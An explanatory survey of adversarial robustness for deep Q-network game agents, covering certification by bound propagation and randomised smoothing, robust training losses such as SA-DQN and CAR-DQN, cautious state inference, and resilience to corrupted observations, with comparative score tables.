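Certifying a decision means proving that no allowed perturbation can make another action's value exceed the preferred action's. Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to do this. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take, such as 0.5 ± 1/255, and calculates the resulting range for each unit in the first layer. If a unit computes a weighted sum, the half-width of its range is the sum of its inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Where the network sets negative numbers to zero, any negative end of a range also becomes zero. The calculation continues layer by layer to the output, and the decision is safe if the preferred action's lowest possible value exceeds the highest possible value of every other action.

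These ranges always contain every value the attack can produce, but they are often too wide because the method treats units as if they varied independently. Suppose two hidden units both copy the same pixel, which has brightness 0.5. The value of "up" is the first unit plus 0.1, and the value of "down" is the second unit, so "up" is always better by 0.1. With a budget of 0.1, interval bounds give 0.5 to 0.7 for "up" and 0.4 to 0.6 for "down". These ranges overlap, so the method can't certify the decision. With a budget of 0.04, the ranges are 0.56 to 0.64 and 0.46 to 0.54, so the method can certify it.

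Tighter methods, called convex relaxations, keep track of some of these connections by enclosing each unit's possible inputs and outputs between straight lines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that computing plain interval bounds takes about twice as long as an ordinary forward pass, while the tightest relaxations can be orders of magnitude slower. They used a combination that can run in about the time of three forward passes.

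The action certification rate (ACR) is the share of frames for which such a calculation succeeds. It is a lower limit on the share of safe decisions, so a low ACR doesn't show that an agent is vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues trained one SA-DQN against a gradient attack and another with convex relaxations. Both scored a perfect 21 in Pong under attack, but the first had an ACR of 0% and the second had an ACR of 100%. Training with relaxations pushes the network toward narrow ranges, which makes it easier to certify.

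The ACR may also depend on how tightly the calculation bounds the action values. For SA-DQN in Road Runner, Zhang and colleagues report an ACR of 47.5%, while Li and colleagues, who tested the released agent, report 81.9%. A high ACR doesn't imply good play, since a network that returned the same action values for every screen would have an ACR of 100% and would probably lose every game of Pong.

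Another approach is to design the network so that its outputs can't change quickly as the pixels change. Li and colleagues mention a 2024 design of this kind by Nie and colleagues. If no action value can change by more than L times the largest pixel change, and the best action leads the second-best by g, then no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than g/(2L) can change which action has the highest value. It is hard to keep L small while still letting the network give very different values to a screen where the paddle meets the ball and one where it just misses.

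### Certificates from noise and voting

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the screen, adds independent random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the network on each one to get an action. The agent takes the most common action. A small perturbation can change the counts only slightly, because the noisy copies of the altered screen largely overlap with those of the original. The method doesn't require any analysis of the network's layers.

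Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, give the size of perturbation that cannot change the winner:

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the leading action and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The radius R is an ℓ2 distance. If σ = 0.1 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.05 × 2.56 = 0.128.

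The standard attack budget on Atari allows every pixel value to change by 1/255. Changing every value by that much has an ℓ2 length of 0.66 for a stack of four frames and 0.33 for a single frame, which is more than this certificate covers. The certificate covers a uniform shift of about a fifth of a grey level for the stack, or two fifths for a single frame. It also covers some changes outside the ℓ∞ budget, such as altering one pixel by 32 grey levels.

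The program also has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of noisy copies. Sun, Gao and Weng use 100 copies and allow for sampling error by subtracting 0.122 from the leader's share and adding 0.122 to the runner-up's. In the example, this lowers the radius from 0.128 to 0.076. Even a unanimous vote would certify a radius of only 0.116. Each of the two corrections has a 5% chance of being too small, so a few certificates could be wrong over a game with hundreds of decisions. The real error rate is probably much lower, because the correction formula is conservative.

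*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced an earlier method that averages the action values over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. The range of possible values must be known, because the certificate depends on the size of the top action's lead relative to that range. Sun, Gao and Weng give an example in which the average values of the top two actions are 3 and −3, with σ = 0.1 and 100 copies. The certified radius is 0.007 if the values can range from −10 to 10, but 0.086 if they can only range from −3.5 to 3.5.

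CROP, by Wu, Li and colleagues, estimates the range of the network's outputs from a sample of states and clips the outputs to that range. Sun, Gao and Weng object that CROP may overstate the radius if the true range is wider, but the proof should still hold for the clipped network. If the estimate is poor, clipping could make the agent play worse, for example by turning two different action values into the same number.

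More noise makes the averaged values change more slowly, but it also narrows the gap between the best action's value and the others, and can ruin the agent's play. The right amount varies by game. Wu, Li and colleagues tested noise of up to σ = 1 in Freeway, where more noise improved the certificates of the networks that were already robust. In Pong, most agents needed a σ between 0.01 and 0.03. The certified radius in Pong also rose and fell regularly as the ball travelled back and forth.

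### S-DQN and an attack that allows for the noise

A smoothing certificate applies only to an agent that plays with the smoothing noise added to its input, and earlier agents, which had never trained with so much noise, scored poorly this way. Sun, Gao and Weng measured scores in Pong, Freeway and Road Runner, scaled so that an ordinary DQN without an attacker averaged 1. Adding smoothing cut that DQN's average to 0.42. It cut the averages of three robustly trained agents from between 0.87 and 0.95 to between 0.25 and 0.35.

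Their own agent, S-DQN, first passes each noisy screen through a second network trained to remove the noise. The training loss combines the difference between the cleaned-up screen and the original with the usual Q-learning error, so the second network learns to preserve the details that matter for action values. This training doesn't change the Q-network's weights. Without an attacker, S-DQN averaged 0.99.

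Sun, Gao and Weng also found that the usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), was badly suited to smoothed agents. PGD works like the fast gradient sign method but takes several smaller steps, keeping the total change within the budget. The standard version computes its steps on a screen without noise, although the agent chooses its actions from noisy screens. Their version adds fresh noise before each step. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or nearly 13 grey levels, the standard version cut S-DQN's return by 23.6% on average, and their version cut it by 61.8%.

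| Game | No attack | Standard PGD | Fitted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| Road Runner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

Results vary widely between the games behind this average, and each score comes from only five episodes. Allowing for the noise made less difference for the learned attack PA-AD, raising the average loss from 48.1% to 55.4%.

These scores are experimental results, not certificates. Changing every pixel of a single frame by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.2, about 36 times the largest radius that 100 votes can certify with σ = 0.1. A better attack with the same budget could therefore still defeat S-DQN in Pong.

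### Bounds on the score of a whole game

In a deterministic game, certifying every action also guarantees the score, because if no perturbation can change any action, the agent under attack plays exactly the same game. Zhang and colleagues could give this guarantee for their Pong agent, but only for the starting positions they tested.

The guarantee breaks down quickly when some decisions are uncertified. In a game of 1,000 decisions, an ACR of 99% leaves ten uncertified. If each could go two ways, finding the worst score would require playing out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different games, each of which could contain new uncertified decisions.

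One of CROP's methods does search through these possibilities. For each decision, it computes how large a perturbation would have to be before the agent could take its second choice, its third and so on. It then follows every game the attacker could cause within a given budget, and the lowest score it finds is a guaranteed minimum. The search merges positions it has already explored and drops branches that can't change the result. In Freeway, the guaranteed minimum matched the score under an actual attack over a wide range of budgets, so the bound could not have been higher at those budgets. In Pong, the guarantees were useful only for small amounts of noise and a narrow range of budgets. The method also requires a deterministic game, which rules out sticky actions.

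CROP has two other methods that avoid the search by adding noise throughout the game and studying the distribution of final scores. One bounds the average score. It subtracts from the average without an attacker a penalty of

(Jmax − Jmin) × √(2/π) × ε √H / σ

where Jmax and Jmin are the highest and lowest possible scores, ε is the ℓ2 budget per decision and H is the number of decisions. In Pong the possible scores span 42 points. With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 decisions, the penalty reaches almost 42 when ε is 1/255, which is enough to change a single pixel by one grey level. The bound is then practically empty.

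The other method gives a much tighter bound, on the median score. The median under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile of the scores without an attack, given by Φ(−ε√H/σ). With the same noise and number of decisions, a budget of ε = 0.005 gives the 5.7th percentile. If at least 95% of the noisy games without an attacker end 21–0, the median under attack must therefore also be 21. A budget of ε = 0.01 gives the 0.08th percentile, which is too low to estimate from the 1,000 games that Sun, Gao and Weng play for their own bounds.

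An attacker can react during the game, choosing each perturbation after seeing how the earlier noise turned out, whereas a classifier's attacker alters one fixed picture. CROP's derivation treats the perturbations for a whole game as a single list, so it most directly covers an attacker who commits to them in advance. According to Sun, Gao and Weng, *Policy Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) showed that the guarantee for classifiers does not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, and proved a lower bound on the return in a different way. S-DQN has higher certified scores than the earlier smoothed agents, largely because it plays much better with noise in the first place.

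## Defence experiments: training Q-networks to withstand attack

Li and colleagues could not certify any of an ordinary DQN's decisions in Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist or Road Runner at an attack budget of 1/255. With the same budget, one of their two attacks cut the DQN's score to the lowest possible in all four games. To make agents more robust, researchers have changed how the network learns, how it chooses actions, or both.

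### Attacked frames in the replay memory

The earliest defences came from image classification, where developers attack a model during training so that it learns from the errors the attacks cause. For a DQN, the program alters some of the screens while the agent plays and stores them in the replay memory, so later batches pair altered screens with unaltered rewards. This method is called adversarial training, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) lists it among the most widely studied defences.

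Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQNs under attack on Pong and Breakout. They trained each DQN until its scores had nearly levelled off, then began altering each screen with a fixed probability, using the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation budget of 0.004, about one grey level. When they altered 20% or 40% of the screens, scores fell and then recovered. When they altered 80% or all of them, the agent did not recover before the experiment ended.

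Their explanation is that recovery starts only once the replay memory holds enough altered screens. Suppose the memory holds a million transitions and the attacker alters 20% of the new ones. After 100,000 steps, altered screens make up only 2% of the memory, so a batch of 32 transitions contains 0.64 of them on average.

Agents trained under attack also did slightly better in later tests. Zhang and colleagues report that the score under attack in Pong rose from −21 to −5. They then trained their own DQNs with half of the frames under attack and tested them with a stronger attack, ten-step projected gradient descent (PGD). The benefit disappeared against this attack. The table also gives their figures for a 2019 method by Fischer and colleagues, which was tested against a weaker, four-step PGD attack.

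| Game | Half of frames attacked: clean | Under attack | Fischer and colleagues: clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 | −21.0 | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| Freeway | 25.4 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 32.5 |
| Bank Heist | 1,126 | 9 | 239 | 191 |
| Road Runner | 22,944 | 14 | 12,107 | 5,753 |

Agents given adversarial training played worse when nobody attacked them than an ordinary DQN, which scored 21 in Pong and 1,308 in Bank Heist in the same tests.

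Part of the problem is probably that stored perturbations become outdated. An altered screen that fooled the network when it entered the replay memory may be harmless when the network trains on it 500,000 steps later, because the network will have different weaknesses by then. Altered screens also lead the agent into bad positions during training. If the next screen in a transition is altered too, the target includes a value estimated from an altered screen.

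Fischer and colleagues split the agent into two networks. One learns the action values, and the other learns to copy the first one's choices even when the screen is altered. Copying a choice is ordinary classification, so methods for making image classifiers robust apply directly. The copying networks held up well under attack in Pong and Freeway, but in Bank Heist they played badly even without an attacker.

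### Noise in the weights

Another early idea was to add random noise to the network's weights during training. In a noisy network, each weight in the layers after the convolutions is

w = μ + σ z

where the program learns μ and σ and keeps drawing new random values of z. The noise varies the agent's choices, so it takes the place of ε-greedy exploration.

In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (2018), Behzadan and Munir compared noisy networks with ordinary DQNs on three Atari games, including Enduro and Assault. They attacked both with the fast gradient sign method, using a perturbation budget of 1/255. The noisy networks lost less of their score in all three games, whether the attacker had the network's weights or worked from a replica. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the noise makes perturbations computed on a replica transfer less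 well.

The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from only two networks of each kind per game and from the same one-step attack that had made adversarial training look useful. In the 2017 experiments, noisy and ordinary networks failed to recover at the same attack rates.

### Four ways to change the loss

For each batch, the four methods in Li and colleagues' comparison calculate what an attacker could do to the network given its current weights, instead of relying on stored perturbations.

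**SA-DQN**, by Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for each screen s in the batch:

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a⋆ of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a⋆) ], −c }

a⋆ is the action with the highest value on the true screen, B(s) is the set of altered screens within the budget, and c is a small positive margin. Suppose "up" has the highest value on the true screen, but on the worst altered screen "down" has a value of 0.71 and "up" has 0.65. The penalty is then 0.06, and training raises the value of "up" relative to "down". Once "up" leads by more than c even on the worst screen, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the weights.

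The program can search for the worst screen with PGD, which may underestimate the penalty, or use a convex relaxation to calculate an upper bound on the penalty. The relaxation usually gave a better defence. In Road Runner, a PGD attack with a budget of 3/255 reduced the score of the SA-DQN trained with PGD to 0, while the one trained with a relaxation still scored 20,910.

**RADIAL-DQN**, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, penalises overlap between the ranges that the action values could take under attack. Let a be the agent's current action and D(y) the amount by which its value exceeds that of another action y on the true screen, or 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is

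Σ_y D(y) × max { 0, Qmax(y) − Qmin(a) + D(y)/2 }

where Qmax(y) is the highest value y could have on any altered screen and Qmin(a) is the lowest value a could have. Both come from interval bounds.

Suppose "up" has a value of 0.70 and "down" 0.30, so D is 0.40. Under attack, "up" could fall to 0.55 and "down" could rise to 0.45. The ranges don't overlap, but the gap of 0.10 is 0.10 short of the 0.20 that the formula requires. The penalty is D times this shortfall, or 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. If "down" instead had a value of 0.66 and could rise to 0.81, the ranges would overlap heavily, but D would be only 0.04 and the penalty about 0.01. RADIAL-DQN therefore gives less weight to protecting choices between nearly equal actions, while SA-DQN has no such weighting.

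**WocaR-DQN**, from a 2022 paper by Liang and colleagues, estimates how much reward the agent would collect under the worst attack. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, the SA-MDP equation for a fixed policy implies that such a worst-case value W satisfies

W(s, a) = E[ r + γ min over a′ of W(s′, a′) ]

where the minimum covers only the actions that some allowed perturbation of s′ could make the agent take. If no perturbation can change any later action, W is the same as the agent's ordinary value. If a perturbation can cause a fatal mistake ten steps ahead, W is lower already. WocaR-DQN combines a worst-case estimate with the ordinary training target and also penalises changes in the agent's choices, as SA-DQN does. It doesn't need to train an attacker.

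**CAR-DQN**, Li and colleagues' own method, replaces the ordinary loss. For each transition i, it finds the altered screen on which the network's estimate is furthest from the target:

eᵢ = max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of | rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Q(sᵢ′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(ŝ, aᵢ; θ) |

The target comes from the true next screen. The loss is a weighted sum of these errors, with weights

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ/λ)

If a batch has 31 errors of 0.1 and one of 2.0, then with λ = 1 the large error gets about 18% of the weight, instead of 3% in a plain average. As λ approaches 0, the largest error gets all the weight, and as λ grows, the weights become equal. In Road Runner, agents performed similarly for any λ between 0.5 and 10.

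The methods also differ in what they treat as the correct action. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN protect the action the network currently ranks highest. If the network wrongly ranks "down" highest, their penalties reinforce that error, and the ordinary part of the loss has to counteract them. CAR-DQN instead moves the values of altered screens towards a target that includes the real reward. Li and colleagues think this is why CAR-DQN's clean scores rose steadily in training, while SA-DQN's and WocaR-DQN's fell at times in Bank Heist and RADIAL-DQN's fell in Road Runner.

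### Scores on four Atari games

In their 2025 comparison, Li and colleagues trained every defence with a budget of 1/255, starting from the same ordinary DQN. They then tested each agent over 50 games with budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. They attacked the agents with ten-step PGD and with MinBest, a version of Huang and colleagues' attack on the preferred action. The table gives the lower of the two attacks' average scores at each budget. All the defended agents in the table trained with calculated bounds rather than PGD.

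| Game and agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pong:** DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 4.9 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| **Bank Heist:** DQN | 1,317 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,209 | 1,030 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,329 | 733 |
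| WocaR-DQN | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,302 | 1,041 |
| CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,347 | 1,332 | 1,191 |
| **Road Runner:** DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,036 | 23,248 |
| WocaR-DQN | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 47,526 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

Under attack, the undefended DQN went from winning every point in Pong to losing every point, and its Road Runner score fell from about 41,500 to zero. All four defended networks kept nearly their whole clean score when the attack used the budget they had trained for. They did so in Freeway too, where even an attack with a budget of 5/255 left each of them with at least 27 of its 30 to 33 points.

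The defences differ mainly at attack budgets not used in training, where the best method depends on the game. CAR-DQN was best in Pong and Bank Heist, but RADIAL-DQN scored about 50% more than CAR-DQN in Road Runner at both larger budgets. Li and colleagues attribute RADIAL-DQN's advantage there to its loose interval bounds and required gap, which together enforce more robustness than is needed at the training budget.

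CAR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN were also trained with larger perturbation budgets in Road Runner. With training and testing at 3/255, CAR-DQN scored 42,602 and RADIAL-DQN 34,374. At 5/255, the scores were 38,150 and 34,592. The larger training budgets reduced RADIAL-DQN's clean return from 46,224 to about 35,000. When tested at 3/255, RADIAL-DQN scored lower after training at 3/255 than after training at 1/255.

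RADIAL-DQN's results also depend on the size of the required gap, which is normally half of D. When Li and colleagues changed it to three quarters of D in Road Runner, the agent averaged exactly 3,992 without an attack and under all six combinations of attack and budget. It had probably learned to ignore the screen, so the attacks had no effect on it, but it also played badly. With a gap of a quarter of D, it scored 14,678 without an attack and at least 13,226 under every attack. A small drop under attack therefore means little unless the agent also scores well without one.

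Small differences between the methods aren't reliable. In Road Runner at 1/255, CAR-DQN leads RADIAL-DQN by about 1,500 points, but each average has a standard error of about 1,100, which covers variation between games but not between training runs or starting networks. The defended agents had trained for 4.5 million steps beyond the shared network, so the extra training may explain why some of them beat the undefended DQN's clean score in Road Runner.

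With only four games, adding a fifth could easily change the ranking. It is much more certain that the defences help, since all four methods did better than no defence in every game. CAR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN also took the least time to train.

### Which part of CAR-DQN provides the protection

In Road Runner, as noted above, most of CAR-DQN's protection came from training on altered screens, not from the extra weight on large errors. Li and colleagues ran the same ablation in the other three games, and also trained agents on a squared-error version of the ordinary loss. These are the scores under PGD at 1/255:

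| Game | Average error | Squared error | CAR-DQN, equal weights | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.7 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 21.7 | 30.9 | 33.2 |
| Bank Heist | 27 | 19 | 1,316 | 1,357 |
| Road Runner | 0 | 0 | 36,760 | 48,230 |

The other games follow the same pattern, except that the extra weight on large errors adds little. Squared error, which also gives large errors extra weight, raised the score only in Freeway.

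Even that score of 21.7 is limited evidence of robustness, because the agent scored only 21.8 without an attack. An agent that kept the chicken walking forward and mostly ignored the traffic could also get similar scores with and without an attack.

### Working out the true state during play

All four methods leave the decision rule alone. Once training is over, the agent takes the action with the highest value on whatever picture it receives. In 2024, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng proposed an agent that also considers which true states could lie behind the picture. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* describes the method for a small world in which the agent can list every state:

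1. At the start of an episode, the agent treats every state as possible.
2. When an observation arrives, it discards the states that no allowed perturbation could turn into that observation.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest action value among the remaining states. It takes the action whose lowest value is highest.
4. It uses the rules of the game to work out where each remaining state could lead after that action. The results are the possible states for the next step.

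If M is the set of states that remain after the second step, the agent's choice is

a = argmaxₐ min over m in M of Q(m, a)

Suppose an observation is consistent with two states. In the first, "up" is worth 0.9 and "stay" 0.5. In the second, "up" is worth −0.8 and "stay" 0.3. An ordinary agent that sees the first state would move up, even though that action is worth −0.8 if the second state is the true one. The cautious agent stays, because the lowest value of staying is 0.3.

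The agent's history matters because it narrows the set of states the agent could be in. In one of Sun and Zheng's tests, on a continuous map, the full method scored 176, while a version that ignored the history and considered every state near the current observation scored −71.

An Atari game has too many states to list, so for larger problems Sun and Zheng used a recurrent neural network to estimate which states are possible. Without an attacker, their agent scored 19.9 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway, compared with 21 and 34 for an ordinary agent. These drops are modest, but CAR-DQN's scores barely fell in either game.

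Sun and Zheng's method uses worst-case reasoning in both the decision rule and the training target. In November 2026, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng separated these two uses. They trained one kind of agent on a worst-case target and another on the ordinary Q-learning target. Both kinds collected data under attack while using the cautious decision rule. They then tested each kind's action values with both decision rules.

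In one test, the agent had to reach gold on a continuous map without touching a bomb, and it lost a point per step. The attacker could shift the agent's reported position by half a step in each direction. It tried 32 false positions at each step and chose the one that led to the worst action. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training target | Decision rule in play | No attack | Under attack |
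|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Worst-case | 2.85 | 0.82 |
| Worst-case | Ordinary | 4.42 | −15.44 |
| Ordinary | Worst-case | 4.41 | 1.86 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 4.62 | −17.01 |

Nearly all of the protection came from the decision rule. With the ordinary rule, agents trained on attacked data did little better than a standard DQN, which averaged −20.75 over ten runs. This is consistent with the poor results of early adversarial training on Atari.

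The second test used CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 points. Venkatesh and colleagues switched only the decision rule of ordinary DQNs, leaving their weights unchanged. The average score rose from 291 to 500 under random noise, and from 300 to 500 under an attack that searched at random for harmful observations. In a smaller test with attacks on the pole's sensors, the score was still 500 at an attack budget of 0.05 but only about 140 at 0.10.

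In the third test, on a grid of 25 cells where the attacker could misreport the agent's position by one cell, caution became a serious handicap when there was no attacker. Venkatesh and colleagues compared the decision rules by their worst result across games against 21 trained attackers and games without an attacker. For agents that had learned from the worst-case target, the cautious rule did better in 89.6% of 500 training runs. However, its median score without an attacker was −788, compared with 7.4 for ordinary Q-learning.

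The cautious agent usually couldn't narrow its position to fewer than three or four cells, and some of these could be next to the bomb. In about 70% of games without an attacker, it was still avoiding the danger when the 1,000-step limit ended the game. In 268 of the 500 runs, it did worst with no attacker. Venkatesh and colleagues think the main reason is that one cell is a large error on such a small map, and they suggest using the cautious rule only when the observation is ambiguous.

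The rule also slows each decision by a factor of 2.3 on the continuous map, 6.8 on the grid and 34 in CartPole. The slowdown depends on how many possible states the program checks.

None of these tests used Atari or compared the method with SA-DQN or CAR-DQN. To track the possible states in the continuous map and CartPole, the program also used the exact equations of motion, which a DQN playing from pixels doesn't have. The result therefore applies to this method and not to robust training in general. On Atari, the four robust losses gave strong protection with the ordinary decision rule, probably because a change of one grey level still leaves the true state visible. Reasoning about hidden states should help most when the perturbation is large enough to hide information the agent needs, as it was on the two maps.

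### How strong the test attacks were

The scores of the defended Atari agents are only as informative as the attacks used to test them, and Li and colleagues' two attacks sometimes gave very different results. At a budget of 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored a perfect 21 in Pong under PGD but only 4.9 under MinBest. In Freeway, a CAR-DQN trained with PGD scored 26.2 under MinBest but only 3.8 under PGD. Someone who used only one of these attacks would have greatly overrated one of the agents, and a third attack might lower other scores.

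Adding steps to the same attack is a weaker check than trying a different one. Zhang and colleagues increased PGD from 10 steps to 50 against their best SA-DQN agents, and the scores did not fall further. But PGD can miss a weakness altogether, as it did on the continuous map. Ten-step PGD barely affected the standard DQN there, which scored 4.06 under attack and 4.08 without one. A search that chose false positions by how much harm they caused cut the same agents' score to −20.75. PGD changed the agents' preferred action in 28% of the states they visited, but it was designed only to lower the value of the original action, not to cause the most harmful mistake.

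Attackers that learn from experience can find such mistakes. Li and colleagues used two of them, SA-RL and PA-AD, on their robot agents but not on their Atari agents. PA-AD was the most damaging attack on undefended DQNs in all seven of Sun and colleagues' Atari games, so the Atari scores of the four defences may well be too high. Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Korkmaz, which found that Zhang's and Oikarinen's robust agents were still vulnerable to perturbations that do not depend on the agent's policy.

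*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) likewise concludes that earlier robust methods did not withstand stronger attacks well enough. One response has been to train the agent and a learned attacker in turns. This takes a lot of computation, because the attacker learns to beat the current agent and must be retrained when the agent changes. It was also difficult on Atari until PA-AD simplified the attacker's task.

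*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning* notes that attacks within the usual norms on pixel changes often fail to change what an image means. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes an attack that changes the meaning by using a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. In Pong, such an attacker could in principle show the ball in a believable but false position. This change would exceed a budget of 1/255 per pixel, so the training losses and certificates for that budget don't cover it.

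## Stress tests: noise, lost frames and altered games

An agent's input can also go wrong without an attacker. An overheated sensor may return nothing, or a slow connection may deliver the same frame twice. *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2021) introduces the causal inference Q-network (CIQ), a variant of DQN built for such faults.

They corrupted each observation with a fixed probability of up to 50%, in one of four ways. They added random noise with the same variance as the observations, replaced every value with zero (a black-out), repeated the previous observation (a frozen frame), or applied the fast gradient sign method, which is the only one of the four that depends on the network's weights.

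The four test tasks were Lunar Lander, collecting bananas in a 3D world, and two versions of CartPole, one with pixels as input and one with four numbers that describe the cart and pole. None of them was an Atari game, although Yang and colleagues describe Lunar Lander as an Atari environment.

### How CIQ handles a corrupted observation

CIQ converts each observation into a list of hidden features, and a small network uses them to estimate whether the observation is corrupted. It then combines the features and estimates for the last few observations (four in CartPole) and passes them to one of two output networks, or heads. One head computes action values when the latest observation is corrupted, and the other when it is clean. Yang and colleagues took the two-headed design from networks that estimate the effect of a medical treatment, with corruption in place of the treatment.

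During training, the program knows which observations it has corrupted, and this true label i (1 for corrupted, 0 for clean) selects the head. The loss is

L = i L₁ + (1 − i) L₀ + λ C

where L₁ and L₀ are the Q-learning losses of the two heads, C penalizes wrong estimates of the label, and λ is 1. In testing, the true label is unavailable, so the network's own estimate selects the head.

A blacked-out observation shows nothing about the pole, so the agent has to rely on earlier ones. If 20% of observations are corrupted, 59% of stacks of four contain at least one corrupted observation, but only 0.16% are entirely corrupted. The agent nearly always has some good information to use, provided it can tell which observations to ignore.

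The table gives average CartPole scores over the four kinds of corruption. All the agents trained with corrupted observations.

| Share corrupted | DQN | Double DQN | CIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 195.1 | 195.1 | 195.1 |
| 10% | 115.0 | 123.4 | 195.1 |
| 20% | 68.9 | 73.2 | 195.1 |
| 30% | 32.3 | 59.4 | 195.0 |
| 40% | 22.8 | 28.1 | 168.2 |
| 50% | 19.1 | 22.8 | 113.1 |

Training stopped once an agent reached the target of 195, so the table doesn't show which of the agents that reached it was better. The Double DQN had the same number of weights as CIQ, 9.7 million, so size doesn't explain CIQ's advantage.

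Real faults often come in bursts. Yang and colleagues trained agents on independent noise and then tested them on bursts of noise that lasted 2.2 observations on average and affected 10% of observations overall. CIQ still scored 195.0, compared with 112.3 for DQN.

### What the labels contribute

CIQ is trained with labels that mark which observations are noisy, and an ordinary DQN is not. For a fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues added a separate classifier's noise estimate to a DQN's input. With 20% of observations noisy, this agent scored 147.7 and CIQ scored 195.1. Both identified noisy observations with about 98% accuracy, so the gap probably comes from how CIQ uses the predicted label. CIQ's score fell to about 150 without the second head and to 135.1 without true labels in training. The lower score is still about twice plain DQN's average.

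A toy example in the paper shows one way labels help. It has two equally common states, A and B, and a black-out makes B look like A a fifth of the time. Without labels, the agent can learn about B only from the 40% of observations that show it. Labels also let it recognize the blacked-out cases, so it learns from 50% of observations and needs 20% fewer samples.

The need for labels limits where developers can use CIQ. A simulator that adds the faults itself can easily produce the labels, but recordings from a real machine may not show which observations were bad.

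### Measures of resilience

Yang and colleagues also measured how easily corruption changes an agent's decisions. Their CLEVER-Q score estimates the smallest perturbation that could change the preferred action a⋆:

β = min over a ≠ a⋆ of [ Q(s, a⋆) − Q(s, a) ] / Lₐ

Here Lₐ is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two action values can change near s. If the gap is 0.3 and Lₐ is 2, no perturbation smaller than 0.15 can close it. The program estimates Lₐ from a sample of gradients and may miss the steepest one, so the result is not a certificate. With noise in 20% of observations, the average score was 0.235 for CIQ and 0.130 for DQN.

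The second measure, the action correction rate, is the share of steps on which the agent takes the same action it would have taken with clean observations. In the same noise test, CIQ's rate was 98.5% and DQN's was 72.2%. Under the gradient attack, DQN's rate was 9.7%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the definition, because 41% of stacks contain no corrupted observation and the agent should choose the same action on all of those. The rate also doesn't measure how much each changed action matters.

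### DQN on other modes of the same game

Many Atari cartridges let players choose among several modes and difficulty levels. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* trained DQNs on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames, then tested them on other versions. The table compares their scores with those of DQNs trained on the new version for the same number of frames, and with the best score from repeating a single action.

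| Game and change | Default agent, default game | Default agent, new version | Agent trained on new version | One repeated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Hero, start at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout, bricks invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
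| Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 | 193 |

Some of these versions are harder, which accounts for part of the drop. Greater difficulty can't explain the Space Invaders result, because a DQN trained with moving shields scored higher than one trained and tested on the default game. In the busier version of Freeway, the agent trained on the default game did worse than an agent that repeats one action.

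The researchers also tested the Freeway agents on the other versions every 500,000 frames during training. In two of the three versions, scores rose and then fell while the agents kept improving on the default game. This pattern is typical of overfitting, in which a network adapts to details that don't hold elsewhere.

Two standard remedies, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and a weight penalty (which discourages large weights), helped a little. Together they raised the default agent's score from 259 to 456 with moving shields and from 0.2 to 5.8 in the busier Freeway, but lowered it from 43.4 to 31.0 with invisible bricks.

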